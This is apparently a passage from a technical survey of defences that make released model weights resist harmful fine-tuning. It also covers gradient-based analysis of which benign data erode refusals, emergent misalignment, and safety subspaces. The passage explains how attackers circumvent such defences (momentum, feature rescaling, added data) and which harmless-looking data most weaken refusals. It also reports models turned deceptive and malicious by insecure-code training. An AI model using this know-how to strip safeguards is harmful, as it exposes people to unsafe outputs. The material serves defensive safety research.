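No choice of $T$ can do better than this limit, and $T=K_P^{-1/2}$ reaches it if $a$ and $b$ are the tightest possible values. This choice rescales the benign data so that they spread equally in all directions. The benign condition number is then 1, the lowest possible, and the harmful one is exactly $b/a$.

In this setting, the argument that slowing harmful training slows all training holds only when the defender raises the harmful condition number above $b/a$. If $b/a$ is 50, the defender can raise the harmful condition number to 50 while keeping benign training as fast as possible. To raise it to a million, the defender has to accept a benign condition number of at least 20,000. If the two covariances are proportional, so that $K_H=cK_P$ for some number $c$, every ratio equals $c$ and $b/a$ is 1. The two condition numbers are then equal for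 every $T$, so the defence has no selectivity.

For a small example, take

$$K_P=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_H=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratio of harmful to benign spread is 0.02 along the first axis, 1 along the second and between these values in every other direction, so $b/a=50$. Multiplying out gives $H_P=\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $H_H=\mathrm{diag}(0.02,1)$. The table also shows how many steps gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ needs to remove 99% of the error in the flattest direction.

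| Task | Condition number, raw inputs | Condition number with $T$ | Steps, raw inputs | Steps with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100 | 1 | 459 | 1 |
| Harmful | 2 | 50 | 7 | 228 |

The feature map shrinks the first input by a factor of ten. The benign data, which varied mostly along that axis, now vary about equally along both. The harmful data, which already varied almost equally along both, now vary mostly along the second. This makes the benign task much faster to learn and the harmful task much slower, even though both tasks use both axes and train the same two weights.

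### Shared axes and proportional spread

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the angles between the singular vectors of the two covariances, which are the main axes along which each dataset spreads. They write that if these axes coincide when sorted by size, no feature map can both maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the benign one. In the example above, the axes coincide in the same order, yet $T$ minimises the benign condition number and multiplies the harmful one by 25. Their claim is correct if "maximise" means raising the harmful condition number without limit, but then it applies to any two covariances with some spread in every direction, whether or not their axes coincide.

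Different axes do not guarantee much selectivity either. Suppose $K_P=\mathrm{diag}(1.1,1)$ and $K_H=\mathrm{diag}(1,1.1)$. The benign data spread most along the first axis and the harmful data along the second, so the main axes are at right angles. But the ratios are about 0.91 and 1.1, so $b/a$ is only 1.21, because each dataset spreads almost equally in all directions. With $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, the same right angle gives $b/a=10{,}000$. Judging whether a linear defence can be selective therefore requires the range of the ratio over all directions.

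The focus on angles comes from a formula that Zheng and colleagues give for the singular values of the Hessian. It adds up the contributions of the data's axes, each weighted by its alignment with an axis of $T$. The formula is exact only if the axes of $T$ on the input side (its left singular vectors) are also axes of the data. For example, let $K=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and let $T$ be a 45-degree rotation matrix times $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The formula gives singular values of 8 and 2, so a condition number of 4, but the true condition number is about 6.2. This does not affect their experiments, which compute the Hessians directly.

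### Penalising one task or both

To find a suitable $T$, Zheng and colleagues train it on a sum of three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the benign task. The second is a penalty that is zero when all singular values of the benign Hessian are equal and grows as the largest one rises above the rest. The third is a penalty on the harmful Hessian that shrinks as its smallest singular value falls further below the others. Each penalty, used alone with small enough steps, provably moves its condition number in the intended direction. Zheng and colleagues caution that these guarantees may not hold for the sum, so the defender has to tune the weights of the penalties.

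Their first experiment uses a public dataset of house sales with 79 input features. The "harmful" task is to predict the sale price of homes in one type of residential zone, and the benign task is to predict the lot size of homes elsewhere. The label "harmful" is a stand-in, since the experiment tests only whether the mathematics can separate two tasks. The researchers compared the condition numbers with those on the raw inputs, averaging over five runs.

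Penalising only the harmful task raised its condition number by a factor of 90, but it also raised the benign task's by a factor of 72, as the argument against selective defences predicts. The two-sided method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 18.9 and the benign task's by 0.053, so the benign task became easier. Both methods used the same data and form of model. The first slowed both tasks because nothing in its objective protected the benign one, even though the data allowed the two to be separated.

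Zheng and colleagues also trained new layers on these feature maps and measured the distance to the optimum at each step. At every step they used the learning rate that reduced the loss most, because a badly chosen fixed rate could hide the effect of the condition number. The two-sided method slowed harmful training and sped up benign training compared with the raw inputs, while the harmful-only penalty slowed both.

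They summarise each defence with one score, the harmful factor divided by the benign factor. The two-sided method scored 356 on the house data. On a log scale, about half of that score comes from making the benign task easier than it was on the raw inputs, which a developer could also do without any defence. A rival method, which minimised the benign condition number minus the harmful one, scored 93 even though it multiplied the harmful condition number by only 1.5. A model can therefore score high while barely resisting the attacker, so it is better to look at the two factors separately.

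The other experiments used images. Zheng and colleagues defined ten yes-or-no classification tasks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a linear model again and tested all 90 ways of making one task harmful and another benign. They also tested two deep networks, a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For these networks, the benign task was ImageNet itself, and the harmful task was either recognising 196 models of car (Stanford Cars) or naming the country an image came from (Country211). The factors for the deep networks compare the defended model with the original one.

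| Harmful task and model | Harmful-only penalty: harmful factor | Harmful-only penalty: benign factor | Two-sided: harmful factor | Two-sided: benign factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, linear | 90.0 | 72.4 | 18.9 | 0.053 |
| MNIST digits, linear | 14.8 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Cars, ResNet18 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Cars, ViT | 13.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 0.32 |
| Country211, ResNet18 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
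| Country211, ViT | 69.3 | 63.5 | 20.9 | 0.70 |

The two-sided method lowered the benign condition number in every experiment. On MNIST it separated the tasks in all 90 pairs, while the directly competing method failed in 32 of them. But in five of the six rows, the two-sided method raised the harmful condition number less than the harmful-only penalty did, sometimes much less, so protecting benign users seems to have somewhat weakened resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

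ResNet18 also lost accuracy on its original task. It classified 68.24% of ImageNet test images correctly before the two-sided defence, 62.36% after immunization against Cars and 65.01% after immunization against Country211. A deep network has no equivalent of $T^{-1}$ to guarantee the old performance. The Cars result is a poor trade-off, since accuracy fell by almost six percentage points while the harmful condition number became only 2.4 times higher. The vision transformer's accuracy rose slightly, from 81.78% to 82.79% and 83.17%, perhaps because the procedure included more training on ImageNet.

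The condition numbers of the deep networks are rough estimates. Zheng and colleagues computed them from 20 random groups of 100 images each, but the networks produce 512 or 768 features, so each group covers only some of the directions in which the new layer can move. They also measured learning directly by training new layers to recognise cars, which was slowest under the two-sided defence on both networks. On the vision transformer, however, the harmful condition number rose to 13.1 times the original under the harmful-only penalty and 7.9 times under the two-sided defence, so it did not correctly rank the defences by how well they slowed the attacker.

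### Attackers outside the linear setting

Linear probing is a weak attack. An attacker who downloads a model can train all of its layers, including $T$. The loss is then no longer quadratic in the trained weights, so the bound does not apply. In a purely linear model, the attacker could even discard $T$ and train on the raw inputs. Discarding $T$ is less attractive in a deep network, because its features are usually worth keeping, but the attacker can still adjust them.

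The defence also assumes plain gradient descent. Momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step over into the next, improves the best long-run factor on a quadratic loss from $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}.$$

As *Why Momentum Really Works* puts it, momentum in effect takes the square root of the condition number. For the harmful task in the small example, which has a condition number of 50, the error then shrinks by about 25% per step instead of 4%. Rescaling the features works even better. The attacker has the harmful data and the feature map, so they can compute $H_H$ and multiply the features by $H_H^{-1/2}$, which reduces the condition number to 1. With 768 features, this takes a modern computer well under a minute. The attacker could also solve the least-squares problem directly, without gradient descent.

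Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight separately, fall between these cases. They can largely undo the defence in the small example because the flat direction lines up with one of the weights. The defender can prevent this by rotating the features by 45 degrees. The condition number stays at 50, but both weights then have the same curvature, so rescaling them separately no longer helps.

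Finally, the defender needs to know both datasets. Zheng and colleagues compute $K_H$ from the harmful data and $K_P$ from one benign task, but an attacker with different data has a different covariance. In the small example, the attacker could add an equal amount of benign inputs labelled for the harmful task. The covariance then becomes $K_H+K_P$, and the condition number with $T$ drops from 50 to about 2. If the same linear rule fits all the data, the attacker learns it almost as fast as without the defence. In the house-price experiment, the added data would be homes from other zones with their sale prices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, retested four immunization methods, including this one on ResNet-18, and found that protection weakened substantially when the attacker's data or training settings differed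 from those the defender had assumed.

The second condition for an immunized model protects only the benign task that the defender chose. A legitimate dataset whose covariance is proportional to $K_H$ has the same condition number as the harmful one, so the defence hinders fine-tuning on both equally.

The defender may be able to do more with a deep network than the bound suggests. A linear map can only stretch and rotate the inputs, but a non-linear network can send harmful and benign inputs to different regions of its feature space, even if the inputs' covariances are proportional. Identical inputs still produce identical features in any network. A language model therefore produces the same activations for a harmful prompt whether a refusal or a compliant answer follows. The activations differ from the first word of the answer onward, because each word becomes part of the input for the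 next.

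## How far the gradients of harmful and benign examples differ

Premise 2 of the argument against selective defences is that harmful and benign training require updates in the same directions. Researchers can test this on a real language model by computing the gradient of each training example and comparing it with the gradients of harmful examples. Most who have done so wanted to find and delete bad training data. Their measurements also matter for release-time defences, because a fixed defence can treat two datasets differently only if the datasets produce different activations or gradients.

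### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues had shown that ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, went looking for the examples responsible. They gave each benign example $z$ the score

$$\text{score}(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the example, $g_{\text{harm}}$ the average gradient of ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the average for the same requests paired with refusals. They rescaled the gradients to length 1 and computed them from the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually either refuses or begins to help. An example scores high if a training step on it teaches compliance with those ten requests more than it teaches refusal.

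They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate in the table is the share of answers that GPT-3.5 gave the worst harmfulness grade. It was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

| Training data | Attack success, Alpaca | Attack success, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
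| 100 with the highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The highest-scoring harmless examples from Alpaca did as much damage as openly harmful data. But the score works only because of the subtraction. The first term alone, alignment with harmful gradients, was a poor guide to how training affected the model's safety. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by that term, the top 100 examples produced an attack success rate of 4.9% and the bottom 100 produced 47.9%. They suspect some confounding factor. One possibility is that the compliant answers and the refusals, which respond to the same ten requests, have gradients that share a large component unrelated to refusing, and the subtraction cancels it.

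The average cosine with the harmful gradients was also small: 0.05 for examples in list format, 0.01 for GSM8K maths problems and about −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. A defence that blocked the harmful direction would remove about $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of a benign user's first-order progress on the list examples. Premise 2 looks weak on these figures, but fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems raised the attack success rate to 41%. The random Alpaca examples raised it to 13%, although their gradients slightly opposed the harmful ones and so should have made harmful answers less likely. The first-order identity describes one small step from the released weights, whereas these runs took 25 steps at a practical learning rate.

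The format of an answer can matter more than its content. When He et al. rewrote the answers in the random Alpaca examples as lists and trained on them again, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that the model learns to open with "1." instead of an apology. A user who fine-tunes a model only to get bullet points would be training the same behavior.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ranks benign examples by $\|g(z)\|^2$, which requires no harmful reference data. This quantity is proportional to how much a small step on an example lowers its own loss. The ranking was corrected for answer length because the raw version picked mostly very short answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 examples chosen this way raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 1.18 to 3.47 with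 Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly. Random examples left it at 1.13 and 1.21, and the method of He and colleagues reached 3.52 and 3.40. The size of a benign gradient thus predicted damage about as well as its direction did. *Antibody* (2026) reports that openly harmful examples also had large gradients relative to benign ones in a model with standard safety training.

Activations gave less consistent results. He and colleagues also ranked examples by how close their final hidden states were to those of harmful examples. This worked very well on Alpaca (71.0%), but on GSM8K the ranking was reversed, with 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom 100. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) had more success by projecting activations onto a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". In many of its tests, this method came close to gradient-based scores and took about a twentieth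 of the time. This result is mildly encouraging for release-time defences that respond to activations.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because the training data and the resulting harm concern different subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with undisclosed security flaws gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on topics unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's message said it was for teaching. The effect can also be hard to detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat answered ordinary questions normally, and the misalignment appeared only when the system prompt mentioned coding.

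Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, asked whether gradients link the insecure code to the harmful answers that emerge later. A full gradient is as large as the model itself, so they had to compress it. In a linear layer, a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' outer products $dx^{\mathsf T}$ of error signal and activation. Fixed random matrices shrink every $d$ and every $x$ to 32 numbers, which turns the layer's gradient into a 32-by-32 matrix and preserves inner products on average. The method then keeps only the best approximation of this matrix by a single outer product $uv^{\mathsf T}$, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity of two documents is

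$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\ell}(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

summed over the layers $\ell$. This has the same form as the inner product for two single tokens. Reddy and colleagues use only the last four blocks of the network, because computing gradients further down is slow and added little in their tests. They also leave out the correction for curvature that influence methods usually include, since they need only a ranking.

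The researchers took two models that others had already made misaligned by fine-tuning them on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They collected clearly harmful answers from each model to questions unrelated to code. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were, on average, to the gradients of those answers.

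The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well such a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Reddy and colleagues found an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, so the gradients reflect the connection weakly in Qwen and fairly clearly in Mistral.

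However, these gradients come from models already trained on insecure code, whereas a release-time defender shapes the weights from which an attacker starts. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the measurement on the two models before that training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. In Mistral, the secure code's gradients resembled those of the harmful answers slightly more than the insecure code's did. Across five Qwen coding models without the insecure-code training, larger models did not consistently score higher. The AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

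The signal also depends on which model computes the gradients. With the misaligned Mistral model and harmful answers from Qwen, the AUC was still 0.832. With the misaligned Qwen model and Mistral's answers, it was 0.247, so the secure example scored higher in about three out of four pairs. A defender who calibrated a rule on one combination would have misranked most pairs in the other.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, seems at first to contradict the weak results before misalignment. He compared the insecure code with the same code framed as teaching material, so that only the user's message differed. In the Qwen model before insecure-code training, gradients within each dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. He reads this as a sign that the two framings push the model in opposing directions.

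However, the opposition may arise because Giordani subtracted the overall mean from the gradients before computing cosines. With two groups of equal size, this makes the group averages point in exactly opposite directions, however similar they were before. For example, the vectors $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, $(1,0)$, leaves $(0,\,0.1)$ and $(0,\,-0.1)$, which have a cosine of −1. His plots are good evidence that the framing shifts the gradient consistently, at least in the one late-layer matrix he examined, but they do not show that a step on one dataset undoes a step on the other. They also do not conflict with Reddy and colleagues, since two datasets can differ consistently along a direction that has little to do with harmful answers.

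### What an AUC costs

An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, and a defence has to pick one. To turn it into a cost, suppose for illustration that the scores of insecure and secure examples follow two normal distributions with the same variance, whose means lie $\delta$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUC of 0.865 corresponds to $\delta=1.56$ and one of 0.604 to $\delta=0.37$. A threshold that catches 90% of the insecure examples also flags a share $1-\Phi(\delta-1.28)$ of the secure ones. The last two columns below follow from the normal assumption and are not measurements.

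| Model | Measured AUC | Secure code flagged when 90% of insecure is caught | Insecure code caught when 1% of secure is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, misaligned | 0.865 | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen, misaligned | 0.604 | 82% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, before misalignment | 0.552 | 86% | 1.6% |
| Mistral, before misalignment | 0.431 | 94% | 0.5% |

Even in the best case, a rule strict enough to catch most of the insecure code also blocks two-fifths of the secure code. If one example in a hundred were insecure, the rule would block about 43 secure examples for each insecure one it caught. In the released models, it would do little or no better than blocking examples at random.

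Better detectors also miss many harmful prompts at strict thresholds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a detector that finds harmful prompts from a small model's activations with an AUC of 0.975. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 65% of the harmful prompts, close to the 67% that the formula for normal distributions predicts.

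A threshold can also fail on new data. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a gradient-based detector of harmful conversations. A threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.85% of real harmless ones. Both studies concern prompts at the time of use, not training data. But a release-time defence with a built-in threshold is especially prone to this second problem, because its designer must choose the threshold before anyone's fine-tuning data exist.

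A low AUC for one score does not prove that the data are hard to tell apart, because another way of reading the same examples might separate them far better. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, for example, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, while a gradient-based influence score reached 0.917.

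Even so, the influence score was at least as good at choosing which examples to delete. Predicting how an example will affect a model is a different task from labelling it as harmful. In a dataset consisting only of bad career advice, deleting the most influential fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Here too the ranking was partly specific to the model. On some datasets, influence scores from different models were negatively correlated, whereas scores from runs of one model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

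### Filtering a million examples

A weak score can still be useful to someone who controls the data, because deleting examples from a large dataset has little downside. Reddy and colleagues applied their score to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset, removed the fifth of Tulu 3 with the most similar gradients, and called the rest SafeTulu. Computing the gradients with a small Qwen model took about an hour on eight GPUs.

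They then trained four models on the full and filtered versions and attacked them with GCG. This method searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Model trained | Full dataset | Random fifth removed | Fifth chosen by a language-model judge removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
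| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Success rates for a second attack, which works towards the harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell by three to seven points. On six tests covering general knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, the filtering lowered no model's average by more than about one point, and some averages rose.

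One small Qwen model chose the data for all four models, so this signal transferred much better than the one from insecure code. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Here the reference answers were openly unsafe and the score only had to pick out ordinary examples that resembled them, whereas in the emergent misalignment test it had to link computer code to harmful remarks on other subjects.

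The ranking was useful only at its extreme. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought the attack success rate for the small Llama model back up to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including plain refusals of harmful requests. Similarity to unsafe answers probably reflects their topics as well as their compliance. Such mistakes hardly matter in a collection of nearly a million examples, but they would matter much more to a company that lost a fifth of its 500 specialised examples.

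The deleted data were often ordinary, with disproportionately many requests for a simple Python function and worked solutions in which a program had crashed with an error message. Reddy and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that short, direct help reinforces a general habit of complying immediately. *DataShield* (2026) analyzes models' internal activations and reaches a similar view, finding that benign fine-tuning raises compliance overall.

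### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

If compliance is the shared component, harmless data should weaken safety most when the model initially refuses the instructions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Offset Learning* by rewording harmless instructions so that the model often refused them, then training it on the reworded instructions paired with the original harmless answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the data. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 2.82 on harmful requests, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary benign examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones.

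The toy model whose replies begin with either "Sorry" or "Sure" shows why. If the model refuses a harmless request with probability 0.9, training it to answer produces exactly the same error signal as training it to comply with a harmful request that it refuses equally often. The inner product of the two signals is 1.62, compared with 0.18 when the model already answers the harmless request with probability 0.9. At this layer, and with equally similar hidden states, training the model to answer a harmless request it usually refuses therefore pushes it nine times as hard towards harmful compliance as training it on one it usually answers.

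Wang and colleagues varied the initial refusal rate and kept the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in four datasets built from the same 100 examples. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Wang and colleagues used only one training run per dataset, but the score rose with each increase in the refusal rate.

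Initial refusal was not sufficient, though. In another experiment, two datasets had the same answers and similar refusal rates (94% and 91%), but the model did not refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on one and 69% after training on the other. The prompts in the 5% dataset had a predictable surface feature, and the model could apparently learn a narrow exception for prompts with that feature. Without such a feature, it had to become less inclined to refuse in general. The harm therefore depends partly on how the model generalises from the data, which cannot be reliably inferred from an example's content or its first gradient.

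A defence that targets the change from refusing to complying could also interfere with benign fine-tuning. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and a hospital or security firm may fine-tune a model to stop it from doing so. The training data would contain nothing harmful, but they would change the model in much the same way as an attacker's data.

### From single examples to whole training runs

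Small differences between examples add up over a dataset. With $\delta=0.37$, as for the misaligned Qwen model, the averages of 100 independent scores would lie 3.7 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.996. Measurements of finished models also show that whole runs are much easier to tell apart than single examples. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compared the result with updates from known harmful and harmless runs. They tested pairs of runs that used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The score from this comparison separated the complying runs from the refusing ones with an AUC of 0.988.

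Someone who runs the training can use both kinds of evidence. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for hosted services. The service first trains on the customer's data and tests the resulting model. If the model fails, the filter removes the examples whose gradients most reduce a measure of refusal, and the service trains again. This kept attack success rates below 6%. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* instead edits the updates, subtracting the part of a user's gradient that directly opposes a safety gradient.

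A defender who has released the weights can do none of this, but they can use the average difference between harmful and benign gradients to choose a direction to hinder in advance. This defence does not need to classify single examples correctly, because its effect builds up over the fine-tuning run, as the difference does. The angle between the total updates therefore matters more here than the AUC.

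Wang and colleagues measured these angles in one set of weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25 steps into training. The update from ordinary benign data had a cosine of 0.11 with the update from the harmful dataset LLM-LAT and 0.29 with the update from another harmful dataset, ShadowAlign. All the runs began from the same LoRA initialisation, which may have made the updates look more alike. As a rough estimate from the first-order formula, blocking the harmful direction would reduce the progress of benign training by about 1% for LLM-LAT and 8% for ShadowAlign. Benign and harmful training clearly did not need the same directions here, contrary to premise 2.

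But the cosine between the two harmful updates was only 0.26. By the same formula, blocking the ShadowAlign direction would reduce the progress of an attacker who used LLM-LAT by about 7%, slightly less than it would reduce the benign user's.

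## Whether safety occupies a separate part of the network

A defender who wants to hinder harmful training in advance has to decide where in the network to intervene. This would be easier if refusing, or producing harmful answers, depended on weights or directions that play no part in ordinary skills. The defender could then protect or remove that part of the network and leave the rest free for benign fine-tuning. Two groups have looked for such a part using different methods. One found none, and the other found a tiny set of weights that harmful answers depend on.

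### Comparing the subspaces of weight updates

A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few chosen directions, as a plane consists of all the combinations of two. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace that carries safety and nothing else. They started from the alignment update, which is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it came from. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition sorts this difference into directions from largest to smallest. With the $k$ largest as the columns of $U_k$, the matrix

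$$P_k = U_kU_k^{\mathsf T}$$

keeps the part of any later update that lies in those directions, and $I-P_k$ keeps the rest.

The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The alignment directions contained no more of the harmful update than of the maths update, although they should have contained more if they were specific to safety. For both updates, the share of the squared length that $P_k$ kept rose in proportion to $k$, and random directions kept about as much.

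The alignment directions still affected behaviour more than random ones did. The table shows results for three of the models with half of each update's directions kept. Harm is the average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Half kept, alignment directions | Half kept, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
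| Llama-2 7B, harm | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, maths accuracy | 13% | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harm | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, maths accuracy | 47% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harm | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are powerful for learning in general and have no special link to safety. But on Llama-2 7B, these directions seem to matter more for harm than for maths. They preserved about 52% of the rise in harm, compared with about 25% for random directions, while for maths the shares were 60% and 50%.

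A filter based on these directions nevertheless failed. The researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harm and maths accuracy fell together. The filter did worse than removing random directions, which reduced harm at a similar rate and maths accuracy more slowly.

These experiments leave open whether some other subspace is specific to safety. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates directly with a measure they call mode subspace overlap. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of two updates, and there are $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them, the overlap is

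$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\mathsf T}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$, so two sets of 400 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.1 through chance alone.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than they would by chance. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. Ponkshe and colleagues had expected the harmful and alignment updates to overlap most, because both change safety, but in opposite directions. When they replaced the alignment update with a safety update, from training purely on safe answers, the safety and maths updates overlapped most.

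The way a model was trained may explain part of this. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares updates from several methods of training a model to reason. The closest directions were typically 6.7 degrees apart for two similar methods, but they were 54.6 degrees apart for ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Ponkshe and colleagues produced their maths and harmful updates with the same procedure and starting weights, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer procedure. That could make the maths and harmful updates look alike whatever their content, but it would not explain the result with the safe-answer update.

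Gradients can also have high overlap without interacting. For example, the updates $ua^{\mathsf T}$ and $ub^{\mathsf T}$ have the same output direction $u$ but perpendicular input directions $a$ and $b$. Their overlap is 1 because the measure compares only output directions, but their inner product is $(u\cdot u)(a\cdot b)=0$, so to first order, training on one task does not affect the other. An update and its exact reverse also have an overlap of 1. High overlap therefore does not establish premise 2, that harmful and benign training need movement in the same directions.

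The activation experiment has a similar limit. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded hidden states for 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. The subspaces for every pair of sets overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models a harmful set overlapped more with maths than with the other harmful set. But two groups of points can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmless prompts lie near −1 on a line and harmful ones near +1, both groups span the line, and a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly. A detector like the one in the previous section, with an AUC of 0.975, can therefore work on activations that overlap heavily by this measure.

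### Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights instead of directions. They collected about 400 harmful answers from a copy of each model that could no longer refuse, and gave every weight $W_{ij}$ the score

$$I_{ij}=W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_H}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

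averaged over those answers. Pruning a weight means setting it to zero, which changes it by $-W_{ij}$ and so changes the harmful loss by about $-I_{ij}$. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model produce harmful answers. The researchers computed similar scores on harmless Alpaca examples, ignoring the sign, and spared any weight that ranked high there. They pruned the remaining weights with the most negative harmful scores.

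Pruning only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made the models give far fewer useful answers to harmful requests, even when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for them. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices did not have this effect. Most of the pruned models' scores on general tests changed little.

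The same weights also contributed to several kinds of harm. Pruning weights identified using malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but a harmful set shared almost no weights with one for answering trivia questions. The lack of overlap with trivia is probably due partly to the method, which excludes weights that matter for Alpaca, but the behavioural tests do not depend on it.

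Pruning also reduced how much benign fine-tuning eroded safety, though the benefit varied by model. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on Dolly and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with lower scores being safer. Pruning the models first lowered the average score after fine-tuning from 0.300 to 0.036 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.204 to 0.083 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.224 to 0.153 for Qwen2.5-32B. The scores do not show whether pruning affected how well the models learned from Dolly.

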